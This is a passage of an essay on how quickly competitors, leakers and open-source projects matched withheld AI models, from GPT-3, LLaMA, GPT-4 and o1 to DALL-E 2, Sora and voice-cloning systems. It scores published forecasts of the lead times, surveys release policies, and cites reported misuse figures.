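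The paid service may have drawn much of the attention to GPT-3. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, excitement about the model took off when customers posted its outputs on Twitter, not when the paper appeared. Hosted access kept the weights safe but let thousands of people show that the model was worth copying. Keeping a model completely secret does work for a while, and Cottier thinks that OpenAI's four-month delay of the GPT-3 paper and DeepMind's nine-month delay of the Gopher paper probably slowed others down. A senior member of OpenAI said of its delay, "it's months, it doesn't really count", but recalled waiting anxiously in case another group published first.

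### LLaMA, 2023: a window that lasted a week

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use, and said this was partly to prevent misuse. Meta had restricted access to OPT-175B in much the same way. Cottier had noticed that any of the perhaps 1,000 people who could qualify for OPT-175B could pass the files on, and he was only 60% confident that nobody had already done so.

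On 3 March, seven days after Meta's restricted release of LLaMA, somebody posted a link to the model's files on the message board 4chan. These files were the same model, so there was no question of whether a substitute was comparable. Meta said that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but that it still thought the release strategy struck the right balance.

The leak also brought GPT-3's abilities to home computers. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, trained on a trillion tokens, beat GPT-3 on most tests. Those figures are close to Cottier's recipe of 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. Within a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Days later, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training that version on 52,000 outputs from one of OpenAI's hosted models, and got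 a chatbot that behaved much like the OpenAI model in a small preliminary comparison. An individual could therefore run a model of GPT-3's class on a personal machine about 33 months after the GPT-3 paper, compared with 25 months for someone willing to rent a server. The date somebody first gets the files depends on the fastest route to them, but as Commey points out, a user who needs several things at once, such as the files and a machine to run them, has to wait for the slowest.

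Meta published Llama 2, a better model, for free commercial use on 18 July 2023. If it would have done so without the leak, the leak advanced public access by 137 days. But the enthusiasm around the leaked version may have encouraged Meta to publish Llama 2.

### GPT-4: forecasts that its lead would last, and that it would vanish

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without disclosing its size, training data or method. The technical report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge the next day that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. OpenAI did spend more than six months after training making GPT-4 safer before it sold access, but that work concerned the model's behaviour.

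OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how the launch would affect competitors. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months, and publicising the model less than GPT-3, would slow the race between developers, but OpenAI launched anyway. Nobody can check that forecast because the quieter launch never took place, but it fits what Cottier had found about publicity.

The best-known prediction of a lasting lead came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2023. Asked at an event in India how a startup there could build a substantial model, he replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", Zee News reported, and added that Indian teams should try anyway. (A foundation model is a large general model that others adapt to specific tasks.) He gave no date, and the question was about small teams with little money. Back in India in February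 2025, he suggested that people had perhaps taken the remark out of context. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks, says low-cost LLMs are now doable* reports that he still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The 2023 remark held up fairly well as advice to a small startup, but it was wrong within a year as a claim about competing with OpenAI in general.

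A Google engineer made the opposite prediction in an internal memo that leaked in May 2023. He argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage, because volunteers working with LLaMA were closing the gap in weeks and for hundreds of dollars. The gap did narrow, but much more slowly than he expected.

Google was the first to match GPT-4. It announced Gemini Ultra almost nine months after GPT-4's release, reporting better scores on most tests, and put it on sale two months later. For downloadable models, the date depends on the measure. Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere, matched the original GPT-4 after about 13 months, in April 2024, on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 16 months. In July 2024 it scored 87.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects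 on which OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4. The later date is safer to use because Chatbot Arena users may vote for a pleasant style as well as ability.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who advises the US government on technology, publicly revised his forecasts. In October 2023 he thought China was "a couple years behind", though he also predicted that it would win (Harvard Gazette, *A tech warning*, 2023). Soon afterwards he told US senators that smaller and often open models trailed leading ones such as GPT-4 by 18 months to two years, which he called the consensus (*The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*). In May 2024 he said the United States was ahead of China by "two or three years probably", which in his world was "an eternity" (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*, 2024).

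Schmidt changed his assessment of the American lead within about six months. On 18 November 2024 he told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind China. According to The Harvard Crimson (2024), he explained that he and other experts had always known that software "leaks" but had expected limits on chip exports to hold China back, and that these had "worked for a while". Six days later he told CNN (2024) that the two-year advantage "looks like it's over", citing three Chinese models released in the past month. In December he thought China had caught up over the previous six months, according to Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*.

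Schmidt's estimate for open models implied that they would match GPT-4 between September 2024 and March 2025. They did so between April and July 2024, so his estimate was somewhat too long. His estimates for China are harder to judge because he never specified how to measure the lead. A lead of two or three years in May 2024 was almost certainly too long, given what DeepSeek published eight months later, and his later talk of "falling behind" was probably an overcorrection. Schmidt invests in AI companies and runs a project to strengthen American competitiveness. At Harvard he used China's progress to criticise the lack of American subsidies for key industries, which is a reason to discount his alarm a little.

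### o1: a hidden chain of thought

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1 and released an early version, o1-preview. The model worked through a problem in writing before it answered, trying approaches and correcting its mistakes. OpenAI had trained it to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn a reward. Its performance rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question.

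OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers, who paid for the text but saw only a summary. Those who tried to extract the original risked losing access. OpenAI said it wanted to check the model's honest reasoning for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the model to make that reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited "competitive advantage". This commercial reason explains the hiding more directly than the safety reason does, because a rival could have trained its own model on the full reasoning. The safety reason mainly explains why the reasoning should stay unpolished.

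Rivals matched o1-preview in about ten weeks. On 20 November 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek opened a chat service with a reasoning model that it reported was about as good at competition mathematics. Eight days later Alibaba published the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored higher than o1-preview on two mathematics tests and, in compressed form, fitted on one high-end graphics card. DeepSeek released its finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. This was 130 days after OpenAI announced o1 and 46 days after it released the full version. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and o1 scored 79.2%. The two were about equal at programming, but o1 scored higher on graduate-level science questions, with 75.7% against 71.5%.

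DeepSeek also explained the method. It started from V3, its general language model, and first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero with no worked examples of reasoning. For each question the model wrote a group of answers, and simple rules scored them: whether the final answer was correct, whether the code passed its tests, and whether the reasoning stood between the required markers. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to

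*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*. If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Comparing answers with one another in this way saves the cost of training a second model to judge them. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, trained V3 again on about 800,000 selected outputs and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

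The DeepSeek-R1 paper describes two approaches that failed, which saves imitators from trying them. DeepSeek did not publish its training data or code, but it released six smaller models made by distilling R1 into existing open models. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the AIME, a math exam. A company with enough servers could therefore match o1, and on the same day an individual with a good graphics card could come fairly close.

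Hiding o1's reasoning probably did prevent some imitation. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained an open model on 1,000 problems, along with reasoning from a Google model that showed its reasoning to users. The training took under half an hour, and the resulting model beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. If o1's reasoning had been visible, somebody could have tried the same thing in September 2024. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek later said that it had not done so deliberately, though the web pages in V3's training data included text written by OpenAI's models. In neither account was o1's hidden reasoning the source of R1. OpenAI still helped rivals by announcing o1, as it had with GPT-3, because it told them that reinforcement learning on written reasoning worked and kept working with more computing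 power.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor of both companies, gave a more careful estimate of the gap in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He judged that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older, at a considerably lower cost. He regarded R1 as essentially a replication of o1, and thought several companies with a strong starting model could do the same because this kind of training was still new and cheap. So the lag was four months for the new technique and 7 to 10 months for the underlying model. Amodei was arguing for tighter chip export controls, which would have looked futile if the gap were very short and unnecessary if it were very long, but later measurements have also mostly put the gap in months. That week Altman revised his own view, telling Reddit users that OpenAI would keep less of a lead than in earlier years.

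### Scoring Cottier's forecasts

| Lag from announcement | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known private equal | 7 months | At most 9 months | At most 4 months |
| Comparable rival service | 14 months | 11 months | 2 months for o1-preview, 4 for o1 |
| Comparable download | 23 months on request, 25 for anyone | 13 to 16 months | Under 3 months for o1-preview's mathematics, 4 for o1 |

The lag got shorter with each model, though the three are not equally hard to copy. GPT-3 and GPT-4 needed very large new training runs, while o1 added a stage of training to a kind of model that several companies already had. A forecaster who took GPT-3's 23 months as the normal lag would have overestimated the lag for GPT-4, and for o1 by a wide margin.

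Cottier made several forecasts in 2022, most of them with probabilities, and he warned that his predictions deserved less confidence than his history.

| Forecast | Cottier's confidence | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The three leading developers will publish less, on average, than in 2022 | 70% | Right |
| Google will publish fewer of its best language models | 65% | Right |
| For five years, at least one developer will match the best models within a year and share its own on purpose | 70% | Missed for GPT-4 by one to four months, met for o1 |
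| Front-runners will stay more than two years ahead of other actors | Not stated separately | Wrong for DeepSeek; he did not specify the other actors |
| About 20 more actors will build GPT-3-like models by August 2024 | Not stated | Probably too low |

The first two predicted secrecy correctly. OpenAI stopped publishing even the size of its models, and Google kept its Gemini models closed but published smaller ones. OpenAI made an exception in August 2025 when it released two open-weight models, but they were not its best.

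Cottier was less accurate about speed. He named Meta as one company that might keep up and share its models, but Meta took 16 months to match GPT-4. DeepSeek, which did not exist when he wrote, met his one-year standard for o1. His forecast of a two-year lead is less useful because he was agnostic about who would be on each side of the gap. It fails if DeepSeek counts as one of the others, but holds if only universities do. By April 2024, the research group Epoch AI had listed 81 models from 18 countries above his threshold of 10²³ operations. Some of these are older or don't generate text, but the list suggests that more than the 20 new actors he forecast had arrived.

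Cottier withdrew his own estimate that even the largest practical use of a GPT-3-like model would cost about a fifth as much as developing it, which he had taken as support for restricting development rather than use. In February 2023 he added a correction saying that running the most commercially successful models takes far more computing in total than developing them, but he kept his policy conclusion. He also thought it more likely than not that deliberate sharing of leading models would fall sharply after five years, either because the leaders had pulled too far ahead or because even the sharers had come to think it too dangerous. That forecast can be checked from late 2027.

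## DALL-E 2, Imagen and Sora: image and video generators

On 6 April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a model that turns written descriptions into realistic pictures. It restricted the model more tightly than GPT-3, which businesses could use almost from the start. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), DALL-E 2 began with about 400 users, made up of OpenAI staff and hand-picked academics and artists, and none of them could use it commercially. Google then described two image generators, Imagen in May and Parti in June, but released neither. On 22 August, the startup Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that people could download and run on their own computers. The lag from DALL-E 2's announcement was 138 days.

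### The reasons for holding back

OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 2 lists bias, harassment and disinformation among the model's risks. Its one warning about diffusion, quoted by Vox, is that the preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". OpenAI did not estimate how soon those actors would succeed. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew complain in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that OpenAI barely discussed imitators, which is odd given how thorough the card is and that others had already copied OpenAI's GPT-3.

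Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers were excited to get the model out because "they were seeing that others were catching up". This implied a short lag, and events were consistent with that forecast. But it was an argument for launching sooner. A laboratory that expects to lose its lead could just as easily decide that waiting is pointless as that the remaining time is valuable.

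*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), Google's paper on Imagen, gave several reasons for not releasing the model. People could use such a model for harassment and misinformation. Imagen also tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Part of its training data came from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The researchers promised to explore ways to open the model to outside auditors, but they gave no date and made no prediction about rivals.

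Parti had similar problems, and its developers wrote in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) that they could not release it to the public. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) quotes a passage in which they add that fine-tuning with LAION-400M improved the model but also led it to produce explicit images in some contexts.

As with GPT-3, the misuse argument for withholding a model depends on a diffusion lag, but the bias argument does not. If a model draws every lawyer as a white man, its developer has reason to withhold it even if competitors release theirs, because another release would add to the harm. Google gave both arguments for withholding Imagen, and the release of Stable Diffusion weakened only the first.

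### How quickly others caught up

Google matched DALL-E 2 within 47 days, and probably earlier. Its researchers compared their model, Imagen, with DALL-E 2 on DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult descriptions. Raters saw eight pictures from each model and preferred Imagen's for both how they looked and how well they matched the description. Imagen also scored 7.27 to DALL-E 2's 10.39, where lower is better, on an automatic measure of how closely the statistics of 30,000 generated pictures resemble those of real ones. Parti, another Google model, scored 7.23, and a version of it with less than a sixth as many parameters scored 8.10. Parti's developers warn against relying on this measure alone, since two models with nearly equal scores can produce visibly different results.

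The Imagen paper describes DALL-E 2 as concurrent work, so Google was not starting from OpenAI's announcement. The restriction on DALL-E 2 therefore did little or nothing to delay Google.

Midjourney, the first rival service that the public could use, opened in July while OpenAI still had a waiting list. Tiku (2022), in *AI can now create any image in seconds, bringing wonder and danger*, found Midjourney's pictures more painterly and DALL-E 2's more realistic. After about three months, an illustrator could therefore use Midjourney instead of DALL-E 2, but it was a poorer substitute for somebody who wanted a fake photograph.

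The evidence that Stable Diffusion was comparable to DALL-E 2 is mostly informal. Axios' *AI-generated images open multiple cans of worms* (2022) described it as similar in capability with far fewer restrictions, and Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, also thought the two were similar. These are impressions from people who had tried both models or seen their output, not results of blind tests. Equal quality hardly matters for some kinds of misuse, because DALL-E 2 refused requests for pornography or pictures of politicians, and even a somewhat worse model that allowed them was more useful for making such images.

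### Why it ran on a home computer

A diffusion model starts with random noise and, guided by the description, removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps until a picture remains. The same large network runs at every step. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 786,432 in total, and processing them all dozens of times takes a lot of computation.

Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway avoided most of this work. They first trained two smaller networks, one to compress a picture and another to rebuild it. The compressed version is a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer than the original. It keeps the picture's layout and content but drops fine texture that the second network can fill in. The diffusion model works entirely on the small grid, and the rebuilding network runs only once, at the end.

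Imagen saved computation in another way, by generating a picture 64 pixels wide and enlarging it twice, but it needed three diffusion models and a large language model to process the description. Together they had about 7.6 billion parameters, compared with roughly one billion for Stable Diffusion. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* said the model needed under 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card and produced a picture in a few seconds. Compression also made Stable Diffusion cheaper to train. Training took about 150,000 chip-hours, which Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, valued at $600,000. That was more than the students' copy of GPT-2 had cost but a small fraction of the cost of GPT-3.

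The Munich group described the method in December 2021, before DALL-E 2 and in the same month that OpenAI published *GLIDE* (2021), on a forerunner of DALL-E 2. OpenAI withheld the full GLIDE model, which had 3.5 billion parameters, and released a smaller one trained on filtered pictures. Stability AI credited both DALL-E 2 and Imagen with insights that went into Stable Diffusion. Casper and colleagues believe that OpenAI's demonstration and paper helped others fund and build imitations. They accept that such generators were probably inevitable, but not that they had to arrive so soon.

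If OpenAI had not staged DALL-E 2's release, it would more plausibly have opened a paid service to everyone at once than published the model's parameters, since it had not published those of GPT-3 or the full GLIDE. Stable Diffusion would then probably have appeared at about the same time, because its developers did not need access to DALL-E 2 to build it. If OpenAI had published the parameters in April, individuals would have had the capability 138 days earlier than they did.

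### The leak, and OpenAI's new rules

During Stability AI's short staged release, more than 10,000 testers used the hosted version of Stable Diffusion, making 1.7 million pictures a day. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reports that just over a thousand researchers got the model files in the second week of August. The model leaked 12 days after hosted access began, by Solaiman's count. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that 4chan users made fake pornography of celebrities with the leaked copy, and dates the incident to 17 August. Going by that date, the leak shortened the lag from 138 days to 133. The leak ended Stability AI's vetting of users but made little difference to when the public got the model.

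OpenAI had been loosening its own rules since May, and took two larger steps in September.

| Date in 2022 | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 April | Selected users only, whom OpenAI asks not to share realistic faces |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 people a week admitted from the waiting list |
| June | Users may share realistic faces |
| 20 July | Invitations to a million people, with paid credits |
| 22 August | *Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion* |
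| September | Users may upload and edit photographs with realistic faces |
| 28 September | No waiting list |
| November | Programming interface for other companies' products |

OpenAI ended the waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. Its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits stronger filters and better detection of misuse, and does not mention any competitor. Journalists did connect the two events. The technology site Verdict mentioned the new rule on faces alongside growing competition from services with fewer restrictions, and Tiku wrote that upstarts had eroded OpenAI's ability to lead by example. Brundage's remark from the spring makes it likely that competition mattered, but it is not evidence about the September decision. The July invitations also suggest that OpenAI would have opened the service soon anyway.

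### Sora and its rivals

OpenAI first showed Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, on 15 February 2024. The clips lasted up to a minute and were far more coherent than those of earlier generators. OpenAI gave access to safety testers and some artists and filmmakers, and said it was showing the model early to let the public know what was coming. It did not predict when others would match Sora. OpenAI released a faster version to the public on 9 December, 298 days later, which made clips of up to 20 seconds. Two weeks before the release, some of the artists protested against their treatment by putting up a web page that let anyone use Sora. The page worked for about three hours before OpenAI cut off access. Unlike Stability AI, OpenAI could undo the breach because the parameters had stayed on its servers.

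Rivals had begun selling or giving away video generators well before December. The Chinese company Kuaishou opened Kling on 6 June, 112 days after the Sora preview, at first only to people with a Chinese telephone number. Luma, an American startup, opened its Dream Machine to everyone six days later. Reviewers compared both with Sora but could judge Sora only by the clips OpenAI had chosen to publish.

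Meta made a more careful comparison in October 2024, when it described its unreleased model, Movie Gen. Its raters slightly preferred Movie Gen to Sora and rated Movie Gen about level with Kling 1.5, which had come out in September. Meta had to use Sora clips that OpenAI had selected, which would tend to favour Sora. On this basis, a customer could buy something close to the February version of Sora after about seven months.

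The first strong candidate among open-weight models was Tencent's HunyuanVideo, published on 3 December 2024, six days before Sora's release. In Tencent's own comparison, which did not include Sora, 60 professional raters judged videos made from 1,533 descriptions and ranked HunyuanVideo above Luma's model and Runway's Gen-3. The model needed around 60 gigabytes of memory at full quality, more than any home graphics card had, but within weeks enthusiasts were running compressed versions on such cards. Alibaba released Wan 2.1 on 25 February 2025 and reported that it scored higher than Sora on VBench, an automatic test of qualities such as smooth motion and fidelity to the description. A smaller version of Wan ran in about 8 gigabytes of memory.

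| Lag from announcement | DALL-E 2 | Sora |
|---|---|---|
| Known private equal | At most 47 days | At most 7 months |
| Comparable rival service | About 3 months, less realistic | 4 months on impressions, 7 on Meta's test |
| Comparable download | 138 days, or 133 with the leak | 292 days on indirect evidence, 376 on VBench |

Video took longer partly because it requires much more computing. OpenAI had also already built Sora to work on compressed video, so imitators could not use compression to gain the large savings in computing that it had given Stable Diffusion. A forecaster who expected the same lag as for images would have predicted a downloadable equivalent of Sora by early July 2024, at least five months too early.

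### What the restricted months produced

OpenAI had brought in outside researchers, 23 by Vox's count, two months before it announced DALL-E 2. They recommended limiting the first release to trusted users, and OpenAI did so. It rejected their recommendation to block realistic faces altogether. Its technology chief, Mira Murati, told Tiku that removing the feature would have kept the company from learning how to offer it safely. OpenAI did learn some of this from the preview. By 18 May, users had made more than three million pictures. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reports that automatic systems or users had flagged under 0.05% of the pictures that people downloaded or shared, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. The confirmed rate was therefore at most about 15 in 100,000, among a small group of users whom OpenAI had largely chosen for their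 trustworthiness.

When OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, the model generated fewer images of women overall, and OpenAI had to rebalance the data. The filters also failed to stop some prohibited uses. Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone obtaining particularly offensive pictures from DALL-E 2, but Tiku broke the rules by editing photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk and generating a realistic scene of protesters breaking down the White House gates.

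Before Sora's release, testers in nine countries made more than 15,000 videos for OpenAI between September and December 2024. Sora launched with a visible watermark, a signed record in each file of where the video came from, and limits on uploading pictures of people. OpenAI carried much of this approach into later releases. Its later image generator drew on what the company had learned from DALL-E and Sora, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes a release that again began with limited invitations and restrictions on uploading realistic people.

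Very few safeguards carried over to the open systems. Stability AI supplied Stable Diffusion with a filter for explicit images and a program that added an invisible watermark, but users running the model at home could switch off both. Mostaque told Tiku that restrictions like OpenAI's reflected a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". Filtering the training data is harder to reverse, and Stability AI adopted it for version 2 in November 2022. Many users objected, and those who wanted an unfiltered model kept using version 1, which remained in circulation. A safeguard developed during a staged release protects people from a later open model only if that model's developer chooses to use it.

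### Misuse since then

Much of the later harm has come from adapting open models to particular people. In 2022, Casper and colleagues warned that users could teach Stable Diffusion a person's appearance from three to five photographs. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Many were openly intended for making sexual images, though not every download leads to an abusive picture.

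The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. The foundation's analysts said in mid-2025 that offenders appeared to be taking freely available models and training them further on abuse material. The rise came in the year after good open video models appeared, which fits that account, but the counts alone don't show which models offenders used.

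Hosted models have not been reliably safer. In October 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard asked Sora 2 for videos promoting 20 false claims and got them for 16. Tools for removing Sora 2's watermark were online within about a week of its launch. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of January 2026, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Grok's image generator ran on its owner's servers, so the company could have blocked those requests from the first day, but it was slow to do so.

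## Voice cloning: from Adobe VoCo to OpenAI's Voice Engine

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of someone's speech to read any text aloud in that person's voice. Between 2016 and 2024, Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI each showed a cloning system and then withheld it from the general public. None of them said when they expected others to match it, so most of the forecasts that can be scored come from other people. Unlike in any of the text, image or video releases, other companies had already been selling similar technology for 14 months when OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024.

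| System | Speech needed | Stated reason for restriction | Status in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe VoCo, November 2016 | About 20 minutes | None; Adobe called it a research project | Never released |
| Microsoft VALL-E, January 2023 | 3 seconds | Impersonation and fooling voice checks | Never released |
| Meta Voicebox, June 2023 | 2 seconds | Misuse, without details | Never released |
| OpenAI Voice Engine, March 2024 | 15 seconds | Misuse, especially in an election year | Preset voices for everyone, custom voices for approved customers |

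### VoCo and Lyrebird

Adobe demonstrated VoCo at its annual conference in November 2016. The program split about 20 minutes of speech into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and built a model of the voice from them. A user could then change what the speaker had said by editing a transcript. One person in the audience, quoted by No Film School (2016), said the presenter had "redubbed what the speaker had actually said". According to The Register's *What's that, Adobe?* (2016), Adobe described VoCo as a research project and not yet a product, and it never became one. Adobe did not announce that it was withholding VoCo as too dangerous to release, though people sometimes cite it as an example of such a system. Companies drop many prototypes for ordinary reasons.

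A competitor to VoCo appeared within six months. In April 2017 Lyrebird, a startup founded by three doctoral students at the University of Montreal, presented a system that needed one minute of speech, compared with VoCo's 20 (The Next Web, 2017). Its voices were less convincing than that comparison suggests. In Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said they had a buzz and a slight robotic sheen, and lacked the sounds of breathing. No listening test compared Lyrebird with VoCo, so six months is the lag for reproducing the idea, but not clearly for matching VoCo's quality.

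Lyrebird's founders thought the public should find out about voice cloning as early as possible. One of them, Jose Sotelo, told KQED's *Coming Soon* that people would doubt a photograph of him standing on the moon because they know image-editing software exists, and that they needed to learn the same about audio. In a version of its ethics page quoted in The Sociable's *Deepfake creators and destroyers are chasing the same tail*, Lyrebird also predicted that if it had decided not to release its technology, "Others would develop it", perhaps with less sincere intentions.

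The forecast has no date, but events were consistent with it. In 2018, researchers at Baidu and Google described systems that cloned voices from a few seconds of speech. In June 2019, a master's student in Belgium published a free program based on Google's method. That month, Clark told the House committee that OpenAI had looked online for tools that make fake media and found many free ones, some of which ran in a web browser. OpenAI had also found paid services but had not explored them in detail because there were so many free options.

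Despite this argument, Lyrebird released its technology gradually. The Next Web's *I trained an AI to copy my voice* (2018) describes a public test version that made users record 30 sentences shown on the screen, so nobody could simply upload a politician's speech. The company said it was introducing the technology "incrementally so that society can adapt to it", which is similar to OpenAI's later argument for staged release. Descript bought Lyrebird in 2019 and, according to its *Ethics Statement*, still clones a voice only after the speaker has consented verbally.

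Deirdre Mulligan, a law and technology professor at Berkeley, doubted that publicity would protect anyone. She asked KQED what kind of "self-help" an informed public was supposed to engage in. Her question is a good one for bank customers. They may know that software can copy their voices, but they cannot change how the bank identifies them.

Outsiders also predicted how fast the quality would improve. Steve Weber, another Berkeley professor, told KQED that what sounded close could be indistinguishable to the human ear "in a year", and that if Lyrebird didn't get there, somebody else soon would. Baumann expected software to need a few years to copy a voice convincingly in real time. Weber's estimate proved too short: The Next Web's journalist found his own clone spooky in January 2018 but thought it might not survive close scrutiny, and the first strong results in published tests came five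 years later.

### VALL-E and Voicebox

Microsoft's VALL-E, announced in January 2023, needed only three seconds of speech to clone a voice because it treated speech much as GPT-3 treats text. It continues a recording in the same voice, speaking the text it is given.

*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2023) explains how VALL-E works. An existing compression program, EnCodec, divides each second of sound into 75 frames and describes each frame with eight codes. Ten seconds of speech becomes 6,000 codes, compared with 240,000 measurements in the original sound file. The first code in each frame carries the most information, including much of what identifies the speaker, and the other seven add detail. One network predicts the first codes in order, using the text and the codes from the three-second sample. A second network fills in the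 other seven, and EnCodec turns the result back into sound. VALL-E needs no further training for a new speaker because it has already learned from 60,000 hours of audiobooks read by about 7,000 people.

The researchers measured likeness with a speaker-recognition program that scores the similarity of two recordings from −1 to 1. Pairs of real recordings of the same person averaged 0.754, VALL-E's clones averaged 0.580, and clones from YourTTS, the best earlier system, which was free to download, averaged 0.337. Human listeners heard less difference between VALL-E's clones and real recordings, rating their likeness at 4.38 and 4.5 on a five-point scale, with YourTTS at 3.45. But that test covered only 40 speakers, all reading from audiobooks. On recordings with a wider range of accents, VALL-E scored 3.81 and real speech 4.29.

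Wang and colleagues warned that people could use a model like VALL-E to impersonate somebody or fool a voice check, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft kept VALL-E from the public because of its potential for misuse. Wang and colleagues did not predict when others would match it, but they did predict that larger models and more data could almost solve the problem of imitating a voice, and that prediction held up well. In June 2024, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *VALL-E 2* that the new model's speech scored better than real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and likeness to the speaker on two standard collections. They caution that the result applies only to those collections. Microsoft had "no plans" to put VALL-E 2 into a product or open it to the public.

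Microsoft withheld VALL-E but published the method for building it. The audiobook recordings and EnCodec were public, and training took 16 GPUs of a type already several years old. Microsoft also released neither the code nor the model for VALL-E X, a multilingual variant, so volunteers trained their own version and put it online in August 2023, much as the withholding of GPT-2 had prompted others to copy it.

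Meta had a better system than VALL-E five months later. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained Voicebox to fill in a missing stretch of speech using the surrounding audio and a full transcript. It scored 0.681 for likeness to the speaker's voice, compared with VALL-E's 0.580. A speech-recognition program mistranscribed 1.9% of Voicebox's words, compared with 5.9% of VALL-E's and the 2.2% that Wang and colleagues found for real speech. The Stack reported that Voicebox could work from a two-second sample.

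Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) suggested that the technology could one day let visually impaired people hear friends' messages in those friends' voices. Meta nevertheless withheld the model and code because of the "potential risks of misuse", and The Independent noted that it did not name any specific harm. Without a named harm, nobody can work out which defence the delay was meant to allow time for, or when that defence would be ready. Meta was slightly more open with Voicebox's successor, Audiobox. It put a demonstration online in December 2023 and invited researchers to apply for grants to study the model's safety. The demonstration was no longer available as of February 2026, according to a note later added to Meta (2023).

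### Substitutes that anyone could use

A free substitute for these systems existed before VALL-E. In spring 2022 a hobbyist, James Betker, published Tortoise, which cloned voices from a few clips of about ten seconds each. He had trained it at home on eight graphics cards. Betker hesitated over the ethics, then reasoned that if he could build it with a computer worth about $15,000, any motivated company or state could too. He withheld the training details and released a program for detecting Tortoise's output. Tortoise was slow and worked best for reading books aloud, so it was a poor tool for live telephone fraud. (Betker later joined OpenAI.)

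ElevenLabs, a startup, opened its cloning service to the public in January 2023, less than three weeks after Microsoft announced VALL-E. The service cloned a voice from about a minute of speech. Within days, 4chan users were making fake recordings of celebrities reading hateful texts, and ElevenLabs responded by limiting cloning to paying customers, whom it could trace more easily.

| Substitute | First public release | How people could get it |
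|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | Spring 2022 | Free download |
| ElevenLabs | January 2023 | Hosted service |
| XTTS, from the startup Coqui | September 2023 | Free download for non-commercial use |
| OpenVoice, from the startup MyShell and university researchers | December 2023 | Free download, at first for non-commercial use |
| F5-TTS, from a group led by Shanghai Jiao Tong University | October 2024 | Free download, with non-commercial terms for the trained model |

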